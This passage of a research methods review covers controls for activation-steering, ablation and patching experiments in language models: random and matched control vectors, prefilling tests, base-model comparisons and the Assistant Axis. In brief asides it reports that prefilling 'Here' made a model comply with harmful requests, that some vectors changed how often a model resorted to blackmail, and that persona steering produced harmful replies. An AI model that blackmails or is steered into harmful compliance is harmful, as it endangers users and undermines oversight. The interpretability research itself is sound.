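Collecting more pairs does not solve this. Suppose every difference dᵢ has a component of 3 along the real vector and 4 across it, so that its length is 5. After random flips, the sum along the real vector is typically 3√n, while the total length is about 5√n. The √n cancels, and the cosine has a standard deviation of about 3/5 however many pairs there are. Luo and colleagues give the general ratio as

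A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where u is the real vector at length 1 and rms is the root mean square. For their main experiment A was 0.61, and the cosines had a measured standard deviation of 0.58. Across 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92. They recommend reporting A and the cosines, which takes no further runs of the model.

A control direction that overlaps moderately with the real vector can still produce most of its effect. When Luo and colleagues pooled all 960 controls and sorted them by cosine with the real vector, controls near 0.30 produced 73% of the real vector's effect, and those near 0.69 produced 91%. These figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model, and the pooled controls also differ in ways other than cosine.

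Reversing exactly half of the pairs reduces the problem, because equal contributions along the real vector then cancel. In a later test, Luo and colleagues reversed eight pairs in every block of 16. A vector for continuing English text in French beat all three kinds of control in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so a strong enough effect can pass these controls.

The near-zero average for the shuffled vectors in *How Far Can You Steer?* is some evidence against a nonspecific effect, but it reveals little about individual controls. Random flips produce positive and negative cosines equally often, so the controls' effects would cancel in the average even if each were large.

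### Directions that mean something else

Steering with a random SAE feature tests whether any direction that the SAE has found would change the behaviour. Lee and Heimersheim pushed GPT-2 Small along features that occur in its data but were inactive in the text at hand. All of these features disturbed the predictions more than plain random directions did, while some had a stronger effect than covariance-matched directions and some a weaker one. The effect was larger for SAEs that activate fewer features at once, so experimenters should report which SAE they used.

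Activations built by combining several SAE features are not a perfect substitute for real ones either. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that GPT-2 responded differently to these synthetic activations than to its own. The synthetic activations lacked the plateau found around real activations, where small perturbations barely change the output.

An unrelated-contrast vector is a closer match to the real vector because it is computed in the same way. For a vector that contrasts honest with dishonest replies, a control might contrast texts about trains with texts about ships. If both vectors raise the honesty score equally, the increase did not depend on the content of the honest and dishonest replies.

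Even meaningless text can produce a steering vector that changes a model's output. Turner and colleagues built one by subtracting the activations for spaces from those for "fdsajl; fs", then rescaled it to the length of the anger vector. It made GPT-2-XL write strangely, whereas the random vector of that length had left the text looking normal. A random direction would therefore have underestimated the effect an arbitrary pair of texts can have. In one safety test, vectors built from unrelated contrasts also changed how often a model resorted to blackmail.

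Deciding what counts as irrelevant takes judgement. In Adarsh and colleagues' experiments, adding formality often overturned Qwen3-8B's preferred answers, even though formality may seem unrelated to a model's opinions. Using several contrasts from different subjects reduces the chance that one unlucky choice decides the result.

Rival concepts are the hardest test, because the control should push the model towards a definite alternative. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* reports, for example, that in Qwen a random vector had only a third of the task vector's effect. A random control alone would therefore have supported the claim that the vector carries the task. But the three structured comparison vectors all had stronger effects than the task vector, which cast doubt on that claim.

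A rival vector can also be too close to the one being tested. A "marriage" vector would probably raise the number of wedding words, and subtracting its effect would remove much of what the wedding vector does. The cosine between the two vectors gives some warning of this, but it is unreliable. *How Far Can You Steer?* steered with the vector for one behaviour while measuring another, in 1,176 combinations. Vectors with a positive cosine tended to raise each other's behaviours, but the correlation was only 0.29, and the size of the cosine barely predicted the size of the change. On average, behaviours moved by 0.006 to 0.016 on a probability scale at most depths and by 0.036 at the most sensitive one. These changes are small compared with the average gain of 0.124 from a behaviour's own vector, although the steering strengths differed.

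### Confounds that controls cannot see

A steering vector can outperform every random direction and still encode something other than the intended concept. Multiple-choice questions often cause this problem, because the vector may encode the letter of the answer along with its meaning. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tried to prevent this in 40 datasets by making "A" the target answer in half the questions and "B" in the other half. They did the same with "Yes" and "No".

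The bias persisted in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, where steering worked better when the target answer had a particular letter or word. "Yes" was generally the easier target, while the favoured letter varied by dataset. In several datasets, the vector moved the score in the wrong direction on almost half of the questions. Tan and colleagues distinguish this steering bias from a model's ordinary preference for one letter, which a correction to the unsteered scores could remove. With steering bias, the letter affects how far steering moves the score, so the experimenter has to report the results for each letter separately.

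A more direct check is to keep the vector and reverse the letters at test time. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with five random vectors of equal length. The standardized effect averaged 4.94 with the original letters and zero with reversed letters. The original-letter average stayed between 4.84 and 5.06 across the five random vectors, so more random controls would not have exposed the problem. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* got a similar result when it changed which label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but part of the steering effect stayed with the old ones.

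The choice of texts to subtract also matters. In concept injection, researchers often make the vector for a word by taking the activation for a prompt about that word and subtracting the average over a hundred other words. If those words are mostly abstract, a vector for "bread" will also contain something like "physical object". Researchers can easily test for this by rebuilding the vector with a different set of words and repeating the experiment. The second set should contain a different kind of word, because large sets drawn from the same list will have nearly the same average.

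Changing the texts used to build a steering vector does not always change how well it works. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* built vectors from seven kinds of prompt for each of 36 behaviours. The vectors for a behaviour pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well overall. Changing the subject matter did more harm in *How Far Can You Steer?*, which built sycophancy vectors from questions about language research and tested them on politics, and vice versa. The effect kept the intended sign in 14 of 16 cases. Among the nine cases with a well-supported effect in the original subject, however, the median vector kept less than half of that effect, so some of what looked like sycophancy was tied to the subject.

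When several concepts are available, the experimenter can try to remove what they share. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* measures how each concept's activations are scattered around a common centre. It then finds directions in which the target concept's scatter is large and the other concepts' average scatter is small, and keeps only the part of the steering vector that lies in those directions.

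To test the method, the researchers introduced a confound by building vectors for ten concepts from examples drawn about 90% from a single cluster of topics. The ordinary vector then had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its score on a steering benchmark fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The projection reduced the cosine to 0.07 and raised the score to 0.543. Subtracting the topic direction raised the score further, to 0.583, so it is best to remove a known confound directly.

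The projection can remove unknown confounds, but only if they also appear in the other concepts' texts. It cannot distinguish a confound that occurs only in the target concept's texts from the concept itself. It can also remove part of the target concept if the other concepts share that part.

### How many controls are enough

The number of controls limits how strong the statistical evidence can be. Suppose k of B control vectors have an effect at least as large as the real vector's. Then

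p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

Both additions of 1 count the real vector as one more draw. If it were no different from the controls, each of the B + 1 vectors would be equally likely to rank first. If the real vector beats all 99 controls, p is therefore 0.01. With 5 controls, the real vector would rank first by chance one time in six, so p cannot fall below about 0.17, however large the effect.

The limit is higher when the experimenter uses several kinds of control and corrects for the number of tests. The last column shows the smallest p multiplied by three, a common correction for the smallest of three p-values.

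| Controls of each kind | Smallest possible p | Smallest p with three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.14 |
| 99 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| 320 | 0.003 | 0.009 |

Luo and colleagues ran into this limit. They had set a threshold of 0.01 but first ran 100 controls of each kind, which could not have given a corrected p below 0.030. They then ran 320 of each. No plain random direction had an effect as large as the real vector's, and neither did any control from the eight main directions, so both comparisons passed with a corrected p of 0.009. Four shuffled vectors had larger effects than the real one, so that comparison failed with a p of 5/321, or 0.016.

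Testing more prompts does not lower the smallest p-value that a given number of random directions allows. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* compared its steering vector with a single random direction on 100 story openings and found differences of +33.9 and −24.9 percentage points at a strength of 32, with p below 0.001. This shows that the effects of these two vectors differ reliably across stories. But with only one control, a test of whether the steering vector differs from random directions in general cannot give a p-value below 0.5.

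An experimenter with only a few controls can assume that their effects follow a bell curve. With five controls, the real vector's effect would have to be about 4.1 standard deviations above their average to reach p = 0.01. That p-value depends mostly on the bell-curve assumption, because five values give almost no information about how often extreme effects occur.

*How Far Can You Steer?* used 20 controls of each kind at each of its 109 settings, and Raj treats the comparison at each setting as descriptive, not a significance test. In one of the three comparisons, the real vector exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the controls at 72.5% of settings. The average effect was clearly specific to the real vector, but at more than a quarter of settings a reader could not tell that vector from a strong control.

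A small p-value is also only as informative as the controls used to compute it. If a vector has a larger effect than 99 plain random directions, that shows it is not an ordinary random direction, which is true of almost any vector built from text. Random directions are easy to draw, so testing 99 or more covariance-matched ones is practical when the measure is the probability of a single token. Good rival concepts are scarce, and an experimenter who has only four or five should report each one's name, effect and cosine to the real vector instead of combining them into a p-value.

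## Comparing with unsteered text, prompts and base models

A control vector, such as a random one, changes only the direction of the steering. Experimenters can also remove the steering, ask for the behaviour in a prompt, or use a base model, which has had no assistant training. These comparisons can reveal sources of a behaviour that even a hundred random vectors could miss: the software, the prompt, the text the model had already written, or the pretraining prior.

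### Running the experiment at zero strength

The simplest comparison sets α to 0 and keeps the prompts, model files, code, sampling method and judge the same. If researchers instead reuse unsteered replies they already have, for instance from a company that hosts the model, the hosted copy may have stored its weights less precisely or formatted the prompt differently. Any resulting difference in the replies would look like part of the steering effect.

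*From Behavior to Mechanism* includes unsteered replies from a hosted copy of Llama-3.3-70B, which asked a clarifying question instead of answering for 42 of 100 requests with a slightly unkind premise. For the steering experiment, the researcher ran the model's published weights locally on 50 of those requests. Without steering (α = 0), the local copy asked a clarifying question 40% of the time, and the judges gave 48 of its 50 replies the same label as the hosted copy's replies. The rate fell to 16%, 4% and 0% at strengths of −3, −6 and −12, and rose to 50%, 60% and 86% at 3, 6 and 12. The difference between the two copies is far too small to explain these changes. A separate unsteered run for the paper's ablation experiment gave 21 clarifying questions instead of 20, so a difference of one or two replies is probably noise.

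The zero-strength run should still pass through the steering code. Some methods rescale the activation after adding the vector, for example, and a mistake in that step could change the output even when the vector contributes nothing. If decoding always selects the most probable token, a run at α = 0 and a run without the steering code should produce practically the same text.

Unsteered replies also show what the model would have done with each prompt. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) steers models from calling one software tool to calling another, and tests this on 210 ordered pairs of tools. It also measures how often the unsteered model names the target tool, which is the rate steering has to beat, and how often it names the tool the request calls for. If the model's choice were already unreliable, steering might change it more easily. Counting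 only the pairs in which the unsteered model chose correctly barely changed the success rates of models with at least 4 billion parameters, which went from 56–78% to 58–78%.

### What unsteered text already reveals

Some researchers steer a model to find out something about it that its ordinary replies don't show. They then need to check that the ordinary replies really don't show it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, made this check for dozens of small models that they had trained to have harmless habits. One habit was to mention submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military, and another was to favour Italian food. Researchers call such deliberately altered models "model organisms". The test worked as follows:

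1. Run the altered model and the original on 10,000 ordinary prompts with replies, and average the difference between their activations. This average is the steering vector.
2. Give the altered model 20 prompts unrelated to the habit, such as "Tell me a story". Generate six steered and six unsteered texts for each.
3. Show the texts to a language model that does not know the habit, called the investigator, and ask it to guess what is unusual about the altered model.
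4. Have another language model, which knows the habit, score the guess from 1 to 5.

They repeated this 16 times for each altered model, with five guesses per repetition and three scores per guess, which makes 240 scores.

In the control condition, the investigator saw only the unsteered texts. For most of the altered models its score stayed close to 1, so it could not guess the habit from ordinary output. The exceptions were two OLMo models that had learned the submarine habit from synthetic documents, such as invented news articles. The investigator did moderately well on these without steering, so a high score with steering would have shown little about the method. Szablewski and colleagues excluded both models from their main results. For consistency, they also excluded the corresponding Gemma models and the models they had trained on the output of any of these.

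A habit that rarely shows in ordinary text can still distinguish one model from another. If a model mentioned submarines in 1% of unrelated texts, a batch of 120 texts would contain at least one mention about 70% of the time. An experimenter who read only a handful of replies would probably miss the habit.

A weakness of this control is that the investigator sees half as many texts. The researchers therefore also tested three steered and three unsteered texts per prompt, the same total as in the unsteered-only condition. The scores were very similar to those with the full set, so the number of texts does not explain the advantage of steering. Showing only the steered texts also made little difference.

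None of these conditions uses a random vector. The habit was recently trained into the model, and steering in some other direction might also have brought it out. The comparison therefore shows that the investigator needed steered text, but not whether this particular direction was necessary.

### Giving an unsteered model the steered text

Because a model conditions on its own output, steering affects a reply both directly and through the words the model has already written. Prefilling separates these two effects. The experimenter inserts text from a steered model as the beginning of an unsteered model's reply and lets the unsteered model continue. If the behaviour still appears, the text is enough to produce it without steering.

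Mishra and colleagues found that making Llama-3-8B-Instruct begin its response with "Here" got it to comply with harmful requests almost as effectively as steering did. A vector that only changed the first word could therefore have produced most of the steering effect.

Prefilling changed the interpretation of a more surprising behaviour. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain everyday tasks while steering it towards unrelated topics. In one example, they asked it how to calculate probability while a feature for body positions was active. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, said it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly relevant explanation. It restarted like this in 7.4% of steered replies, and in 3.8% of all replies the new attempt was better.

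Without steering, the five models tested never restarted in 7,892 replies. But those replies were on topic, so they contained nothing to correct. Because the unsteered control removed both the vector and the off-topic text, it could not show which of them had caused the restarts, and it doesn't establish that Llama had noticed the disturbance in its activations.

McKenzie and colleagues therefore gave the unsteered model the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic replies from steered runs. The table shows how often it then corrected itself.

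| Condition | Replies | Restarted | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, 500 characters of steered text | 200 | 7.0% | about 95% |
| No steering, 1,100 characters | 192 | 13.5% | about 95% |
| No steering, 1,500 characters | 177 | 11.3% | about 95% |
| No steering, 2,000 characters | 109 | 11.9% | about 95% |
| Steering throughout, same source prompts | not reported | 2–3% | about 50% |

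The off-topic text was enough to make the model restart, so the restarts are not evidence that it monitors its own activations. Steering seems to have made restarting rarer and less successful, which makes sense if the vector keeps pulling the model back to the unrelated topic.

The comparison with the steered runs is less exact than it appears in the table. The researchers needed long extracts, so they chose prompts that had produced long off-topic replies. This excluded prompts on which the steered model had corrected itself early, which partly explains why the steered rate is 2–3% here and 7.4% in the main experiment. They also did not keep the steered counts for each length. Still, the prefilled model restarted at a rate of about 7.4% or higher, so the main conclusion does not depend on the matched runs. The 95% success rate is based on only about 73 restarts.

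Prefilling can also test why the model stays mostly on topic after a restart, even though the vector is still active. The first few relevant sentences it writes might be enough to keep it there. McKenzie and colleagues took 447 replies in which Llama had recovered, and scored the relevance of steered text in three conditions. The average score was 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 when the steered model continued a relevant passage that an unsteered model had written, and 54.5 for the model's own text after a restart. Relevant context therefore accounts for a little under half of the improvement.

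The rest could come from internal resistance to the vector or from the words of the correction, which may be more useful context than an ordinary relevant passage. Selection could also explain it. The paper counts a reply as a recovery only if the later attempt scored higher than the first, so the 447 natural continuations were selected for success, while the continuations from ordinary passages were not. Inserting the model's own correction into new steered runs and generating several continuations of each would remove this advantage.

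Prefilling is also limited because an unsteered model might find the inserted text very unlikely and react to that oddness, whereas steering had made the same words likely. Prefilling text from a run with a control vector would help to show whether the content of the text matters or only its strangeness. Lederman and Mahowald use a related method in their concept-injection experiments. They steer only while the model reads the prompt, then compare the reply with one written under continuous steering.

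### Asking for the same property in words

Researchers usually include prompts that ask for the property the vector is supposed to add so they can test whether steering works better than asking. In the AXBENCH benchmark, it mostly did not. Researchers can also use these prompts as controls to study other questions.

Comparing steering with a prompt helps show whether the model can express the property and the measure can detect it. If neither a "formal" vector nor an instruction to write formally raises the formality score, the judge may be scoring formality poorly, or the replies may already be as formal as they can get. If only the instruction raises the score, the model can write formally, but the vector failed to make it do so.

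Prompts also help to interpret side effects. Suppose steering towards formality makes sentences longer and answers more ambiguous. If a prompted model also writes longer sentences but is no more ambiguous than usual, the longer sentences are probably part of formal style, and the ambiguity probably comes from the disturbance caused by steering. For this comparison, the prompted and steered replies need to be about equally formal, since a stronger style usually has stronger side effects.

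A prompt cannot replace a random vector as a control because it disturbs the model differently. It produces activations that the model can reach from text, and a post-trained model has been trained extensively to follow instructions. A prompted model may therefore reproduce the intended behaviour without any of the nonspecific effects that the experimenter needs to measure.

Prompts can also change a model's replies to unrelated questions, sometimes more than training does. Szablewski and colleagues used prompts alone to reproduce the habits of their trained model organisms, adjusting the wording until each habit appeared about as often on the intended questions as it did in the trained models. On unrelated questions, the trained models showed their habit in at most 1.0% of replies, and in 0.14% on average. With prompts, the rate reached 12.5%, even though some prompts included several paragraphs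 forbidding the habit on such questions.

An instruction combined with steering should also be tested without steering. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, the share of steered replies with a restart rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. They accept that the instruction may have helped the model notice its errors, or may simply have made phrases such as "wait, that's not right" more likely. The share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same, which suggests that the instruction made the model try more often without making it better at correcting itself. Running the same instruction on the unsteered model would show how many restarts the instruction causes by itself.

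### Steering away from the Assistant

The comparisons so far have used the same model. Replacing a post-trained model with its base model tests whether a behaviour existed before assistant training. This is the most direct way to look for the pretraining prior, but it requires some idea of what assistant training changed.

Lu and colleagues looked for this change in the activations of three post-trained models. They had each model play up to 275 characters, including a lawyer, a ghost and a hive, and answer 240 questions under five different instructions per character. They also recorded the model's ordinary replies as the Assistant. The direction they call the Assistant Axis is

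v = average activation as the Assistant − average activation in character

The second average covers only characters that the model fully adopted, without mentioning that it was an AI. Adding v pushes the model towards the Assistant, and subtracting v pushes it away.

The test of the axis used 50 roles, such as researcher or lawyer, that the models usually accept while still calling themselves an AI. Combining four instructions for each role with five questions about identity gave 1,000 prompts. The unsteered model received the same role prompts, so a role prompt alone cannot explain a difference between the steered and unsteered replies.

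Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to adopt another identity. Llama 3.3 70B did so most often, and its new identities were split evenly between human and nonhuman. Gemma 2 27B more often adopted nonhuman ones, many with software-like names. Qwen 3 32B was the most likely to adopt a human identity. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, the unsteered Qwen answered that Alibaba had developed it, while the steered one answered that it was born in São Paulo.

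At extreme strengths, Llama and Gemma began to write mystical, theatrical prose. When Lu and colleagues pushed Qwen further, it called itself C-17, a coder who prayed to the god of the code. Such prose is far from the most common kind of text on the internet. The way the vector was built offers a simpler explanation, because subtracting the axis pushes the model towards the average of the characters, which included bards, ghosts and prophets. At a high strength the output depends more on the vector and less on the prompt, so the prose may well be an effect specific to this vector.

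The same problem affects the human identities. Steering away from the Assistant both weakens the trained character and adds something of the other characters, so an invented birthplace could come from either change. If random vectors that disturbed Qwen equally also gave it a birthplace, this would suggest that the model falls back on a human identity when the trained character weakens. If only the axis did, the human identity would more likely come from the characters used to build the axis.

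### The same direction in a base model

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the axis has meaning before post-training. They built it from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to their base models. Base models aren't trained to answer questions about themselves, so they had the models complete openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They generated 400 completions of each opening at each steering strength, and a judge model sorted the completions into categories.

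Steering the base models towards the Assistant produced more speakers in supportive professions, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer with a spiritual or religious purpose. Descriptions of character mentioned friendliness and helpfulness more often. Gemma's speakers also became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and less curious.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant draws mainly on helpful human characters already present in the base model, and that post-training later added associations such as being an AI. The main directions along which the characters differed were almost identical in Gemma's base and post-trained versions, which seems to support this conclusion. But the researchers ran both models on the same replies, which the post-trained model had written, so some of the similarity may come from the text itself.

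Another test works in the opposite direction, by building the Assistant in a base model. *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, a LessWrong post, describes an attempt with Qwen3-4B-Base. The author froze the model's 4 billion weights and trained only steering vectors, either one or three for each of the 36 layers, for a total of 92,000 or 276,000 trainable parameters. The training data were ordinary chat conversations, 1,250 of them in one of the more successful runs.

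With the vectors, the base model followed instructions and consistently called itself an AI assistant. On a small test of 25 tasks judged by a language model, it came close to the official post-trained version. Its main problem was ending its turn. After six to eight exchanges, it tended to continue the conversation by writing the user's lines as well as its own.

The result suggests that the base model already had most of what it needed to act as an assistant. It is weaker evidence about how much the vectors had to add, because they were trained on examples of exactly the behaviour they produced. A vector computed as the average difference between two sets of prompts isn't fitted to the target behaviour in this way. At a multiplier of −1, the model still wrote conversations but was much worse at ending its turns. The ability to stop therefore depended on the sign of the vectors, but the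 conversational format didn't and may have come from the prompt. At a multiplier of 3, the model tended to write in Spanish, and at higher multipliers it produced almost the same text for any input.

This experiment also gives reason to doubt that a base model imitates only human authors. A recent base model was trained on text about AI assistants and probably on many of their replies. Its prior may therefore include "I am an AI language model" as well as "I was born in São Paulo", and the context will determine which appears.

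### When pretrained text shows through

Together, these experiments support another explanation for many steering results. Post-training makes a model unlikely to claim that it has a body or feelings, but does not remove the base model's ability to produce such claims, so an intervention that weakens the assistant character can bring them back.

A base model can help test this. In a hypothetical experiment, a vector makes a post-trained model claim to have feelings in 60% of its replies, up from 2%. The researcher then measures how often the base model makes the same claim.

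| Model | No steering | With the vector | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-trained model | 2% | 60% | 4.3 |
| Base model, first possible result | 58% | 61% | 0.1 |
| Base model, second possible result | 10% | 60% | 2.6 |

If the base model makes the claim 58% of the time and the vector hardly changes this, the vector has probably removed a trained denial in the post-trained model and exposed the prior. If the vector raises the base model's rate from 10% to 60%, it promotes the claim even without assistant training to disrupt. Removing the denial may still account for part of the larger change in the post-trained model.

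Even if the base rate were 58%, the vector might have removed only the denial of feelings, which would be a specific effect on a trained behaviour rather than a general loosening of assistant training. To tell which happened, the researcher can check whether other trained habits also disappeared and whether random vectors that disturb the model equally have the same effect. Berg and colleagues made the first check for their deception features. In concept injection experiments, a base model can help show whether a model needs post-training to report an injected concept.

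The Assistant Axis offers another check, which does not require a base model. Lu and colleagues developed a method called activation capping to keep models in their assistant character:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is how far the activation h extends along it, and τ is the chosen minimum for that distance. If τ is 5 and the activation extends only 3 along the axis, the method adds 2v. If it extends 6, nothing changes. They applied this at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. It reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that had the models play a dangerous character, without lowering their scores on four capability tests.

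An experimenter could apply such a cap while steering with a different vector, for example one for consciousness. If the model still claimed to have feelings, it would be less likely that the claims came from leaving the assistant character. If the claims disappeared, that explanation would gain support, although the cap might also have cancelled part of the vector. Capping along a random direction would show whether the cap itself disturbs the replies. Lu and colleagues did not use the method this way, so its value as a control is untested.

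Some questions weaken the assistant character before any steering. In the unsteered conversations that Lu and colleagues simulated, coding and writing tasks kept the models close to the Assistant end of the axis, while emotional conversations and discussions about the nature of AI moved them away from it. The content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position along the axis. A question about inner experience may therefore move the model a long way on its own, so an unsteered comparison is fair only if it uses the same question and earlier conversation.

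### Why base models are an imperfect comparison

A base model and its post-trained version have different activations on the same text. A vector from one may be larger or smaller relative to the other's residual stream, or may have a different meaning there. If a vector from the post-trained model has no effect in the base model, the behaviour may depend on post-training, or the vector may not transfer. Building a second vector from the base model's own activations, and scaling it to disturb them as much as the first does, would help to distinguish these cases.

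Prompts are hard to match between a base model and a post-trained one. Markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's are routine for a post-trained model but may be rare in a base model's training text. If the experimenter replaces them with an opening such as "My job is to", the base model will mostly continue as a human, because humans wrote most first-person text about jobs. Its high rate of human answers would then come partly from the opening. The experimenter can give the post-trained model the same opening without the markers, so that only the training differs. It is better to use several openings, including some that make an AI speaker plausible, such as the start of an interview with a chatbot.

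Even the experiments on the Assistant Axis don't provide a complete comparison. When steered away from the Assistant, Qwen 3 32B took on human identities most often, but Lu and colleagues did not steer its base model. They tested identities in Llama 3.3 but base-model completions in Llama 3.1. Only Gemma 2 27B appears in both experiments, and it seldom claimed to be human when steered away from the Assistant. The evidence that human identities in steered models come from pretraining is therefore indirect. A direct test would compare the identities that the steered Qwen invents with those its base model writes after the same opening.

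## Choosing the replacement in ablation and patching

Ablation and activation patching overwrite an activation, so the researcher has to choose a new value. The output depends on that value as well as on the loss of the old one. If "Paris" becomes less likely after a researcher replaces a component's activation, the component may have supplied the fact, or the new value may have pushed the model towards another answer.

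Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the effect of information that the replacement value adds, which can make later layers process the prompt as if it were a different one or put them in a state that no training text produced. Only deletion shows how much the model relied on the component, but either can make the model revert to its pretraining prior.

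### Four values to put in the gap

A component's output for a prompt x has a constant and a varying part:

A(x) = μ + d(x)

Here μ is the average output over a set of prompts, and d(x) is the part specific to x.

| Replacement | What it destroys | Does the model normally meet it? | What fills the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | μ and d(x) | Often not | Predictions of the other components, without the constant part that usually accompanies them |
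| Average, μ | d(x) | Perhaps not, since the average may match no single prompt | Whatever is typical of the averaged prompts |
| Activation from another prompt, μ + d(x′) | d(x) | Yes, but perhaps not alongside the rest of x | The other prompt's information, often including its answer |
| Optimised constant, a* | d(x), and μ where a* differs from it | Not necessarily | Whatever does the least harm across the prompts |

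Zero has no special meaning for most components. If a component's constant part usually suppresses common tokens, zeroing it makes them more likely, and the result looks like lost knowledge. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that some attention heads add frequent tokens to the residual stream and that an MLP (a block that processes each position separately) pushes the stream towards an "average" token. Removing these components could have the opposite effect and make a model's answers less generic.

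With averaging, the default depends on the prompts. An average over questions about landmarks still carries the information that the answer is a city, and if most of the landmarks are French, it may also favour Paris. An average over general web text probably does neither.

Li and Janson's optimised constant, a*, is the single value that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible, on average, to its ordinary ones. They find it by gradient descent from μ. No other replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on average. This includes random replacements, because a random replacement does the average damage of the constants it draws, and none of those does less than a*.

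As a rough estimate, suppose the damage is proportional to the squared length of the change in activation, and let V be the average of ‖d(x)‖². Replacing the activation with zero then gives an average squared change of V + ‖μ‖², and replacing it with the average activation gives V. Using an activation from a random other prompt gives 2V, because it removes one varying part and inserts another. The average would be the least damaging constant replacement.

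Li and Janson measured the damage in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". For the median component, the optimised constant did 33.0% as much damage as the average, 17.7% as much as an activation from another prompt and 11.1% as much as zero. The first two figures fit the predicted factor of two between averaging and resampling. But the gap between the constant and the average departs from the simple calculation, probably because later layers in a real model respond differently in different contexts. By this measure, spoofing accounted for nearly 90% of the damage from zeroing a typical component.

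The optimised constant has weaknesses too. Li and Janson concede that it may bring in mechanisms the model does not ordinarily use for the task, and that some components may have no neutral value. The constant could also contain a default answer. If 60% of the test prompts have the answer "Paris", a constant that always promotes "Paris" preserves most of the score, and the component seems unimportant. Using the same number of prompts for each answer reduces this risk.

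The choice doesn't always matter this much. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, by 40.6%. Replacing the heads with their averages lowered it by 36.3%, and zeroing five random heads lowered it by only 6.0%. The choice mattered more in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), where heads were ablated one at a time to identify backup heads, which take over when another head fails. This method scored 0.603 with zeros and 0.753 with averages, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

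### What a drop in "Paris" can mean

Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" 60% of the time, and replacing one component lowers this to 12%. The invented probabilities below show three ways this could happen.

| Next token | No intervention | Lost knowledge | Slide to common tokens | Rise of a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 60% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| "Rome" | 1% | 12% | 0.2% | 60% |
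| "the" | 5% | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| All others | 34% | 71% | 47.8% | 23% |
| Logit difference, "Paris" − "Rome" | 4.1 | 0 | 4.1 | −1.6 |

In the lost-knowledge column, the model still predicts a city but no longer favors a particular one. In the next column, Paris is still much more probable than Rome, but both have lost probability to common tokens. The token "the" may not be a mistake, since it could begin "the heart of Paris", so a prompt ending in "the city of" gives a cleaner test. In the last column, the replacement has introduced a different answer.

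Someone who looked only at "Paris" could not tell these cases apart. The logit difference in the bottom row separates them:

logit("Paris") − logit("Rome") = log(P("Paris") / P("Rome"))

The logit difference resembles log-odds but compares two particular answers, so anything that raises or lowers both in the same proportion cancels out. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend it for this reason. They also found that measuring probabilities can miss components that make the right answer less likely. In their test, the probability of the correct name was already 3%, so no component could lower it by more than 3 percentage points, and the test missed one attention head that has this effect.

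The logit difference can still mislead when the damage flattens all the predictions. If an intervention halves every logit, the difference falls from 4.1 to about 2, whether or not the component had anything to do with the Eiffel Tower. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that such damage can also look like a success. Suppose a researcher runs "The Colosseum is in" and patches in one activation from the Eiffel Tower prompt. The usual score is

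share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome". If it is 4 for the Eiffel Tower and −4 for the Colosseum, a patch that merely halves all the logits moves it from −4 to −2. The score is then 2/8, or 25%, although the patch carried nothing about Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking each answer separately, and in this case "Rome" would have lost probability to a wide range of tokens.

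Unequal priors cause a different error. A model with no information about a landmark might assign Paris three times the probability of Rome. An intervention that removes all knowledge of a Paris landmark then leaves a correct-minus-wrong logit difference of log 3, or about 1.1, rather than 0. For the Colosseum, the same loss leaves a difference of −1.1, as if the intervention had taught the model a false fact. Averaging the differences for the two landmarks gives (1.1 − 1.1) / 2 = 0, which removes the bias.

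A model's default answer can also be correct. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) examined correct completions that models had reached through biases in the prompt's wording or in a person's name. Blocking attention to the subject made these answers more likely. A model that tends to write "Paris" after any landmark could therefore give "Paris" a higher probability when its attention to "Eiffel Tower" is blocked.

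### Swapping in a matched prompt

Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching between two similar prompts to ablation, because the pair controls for everything the prompts share. The patch then traces what differs, such as the landmark when the Colosseum is swapped for the Louvre, or the language when the English sentence is swapped for an Italian one. The other prompt's answer is also known in advance. If patching an activation from the Colosseum prompt into the Louvre prompt makes "Rome" more likely, the patch has transferred something about the Colosseum, which a general shift toward common tokens would not explain.

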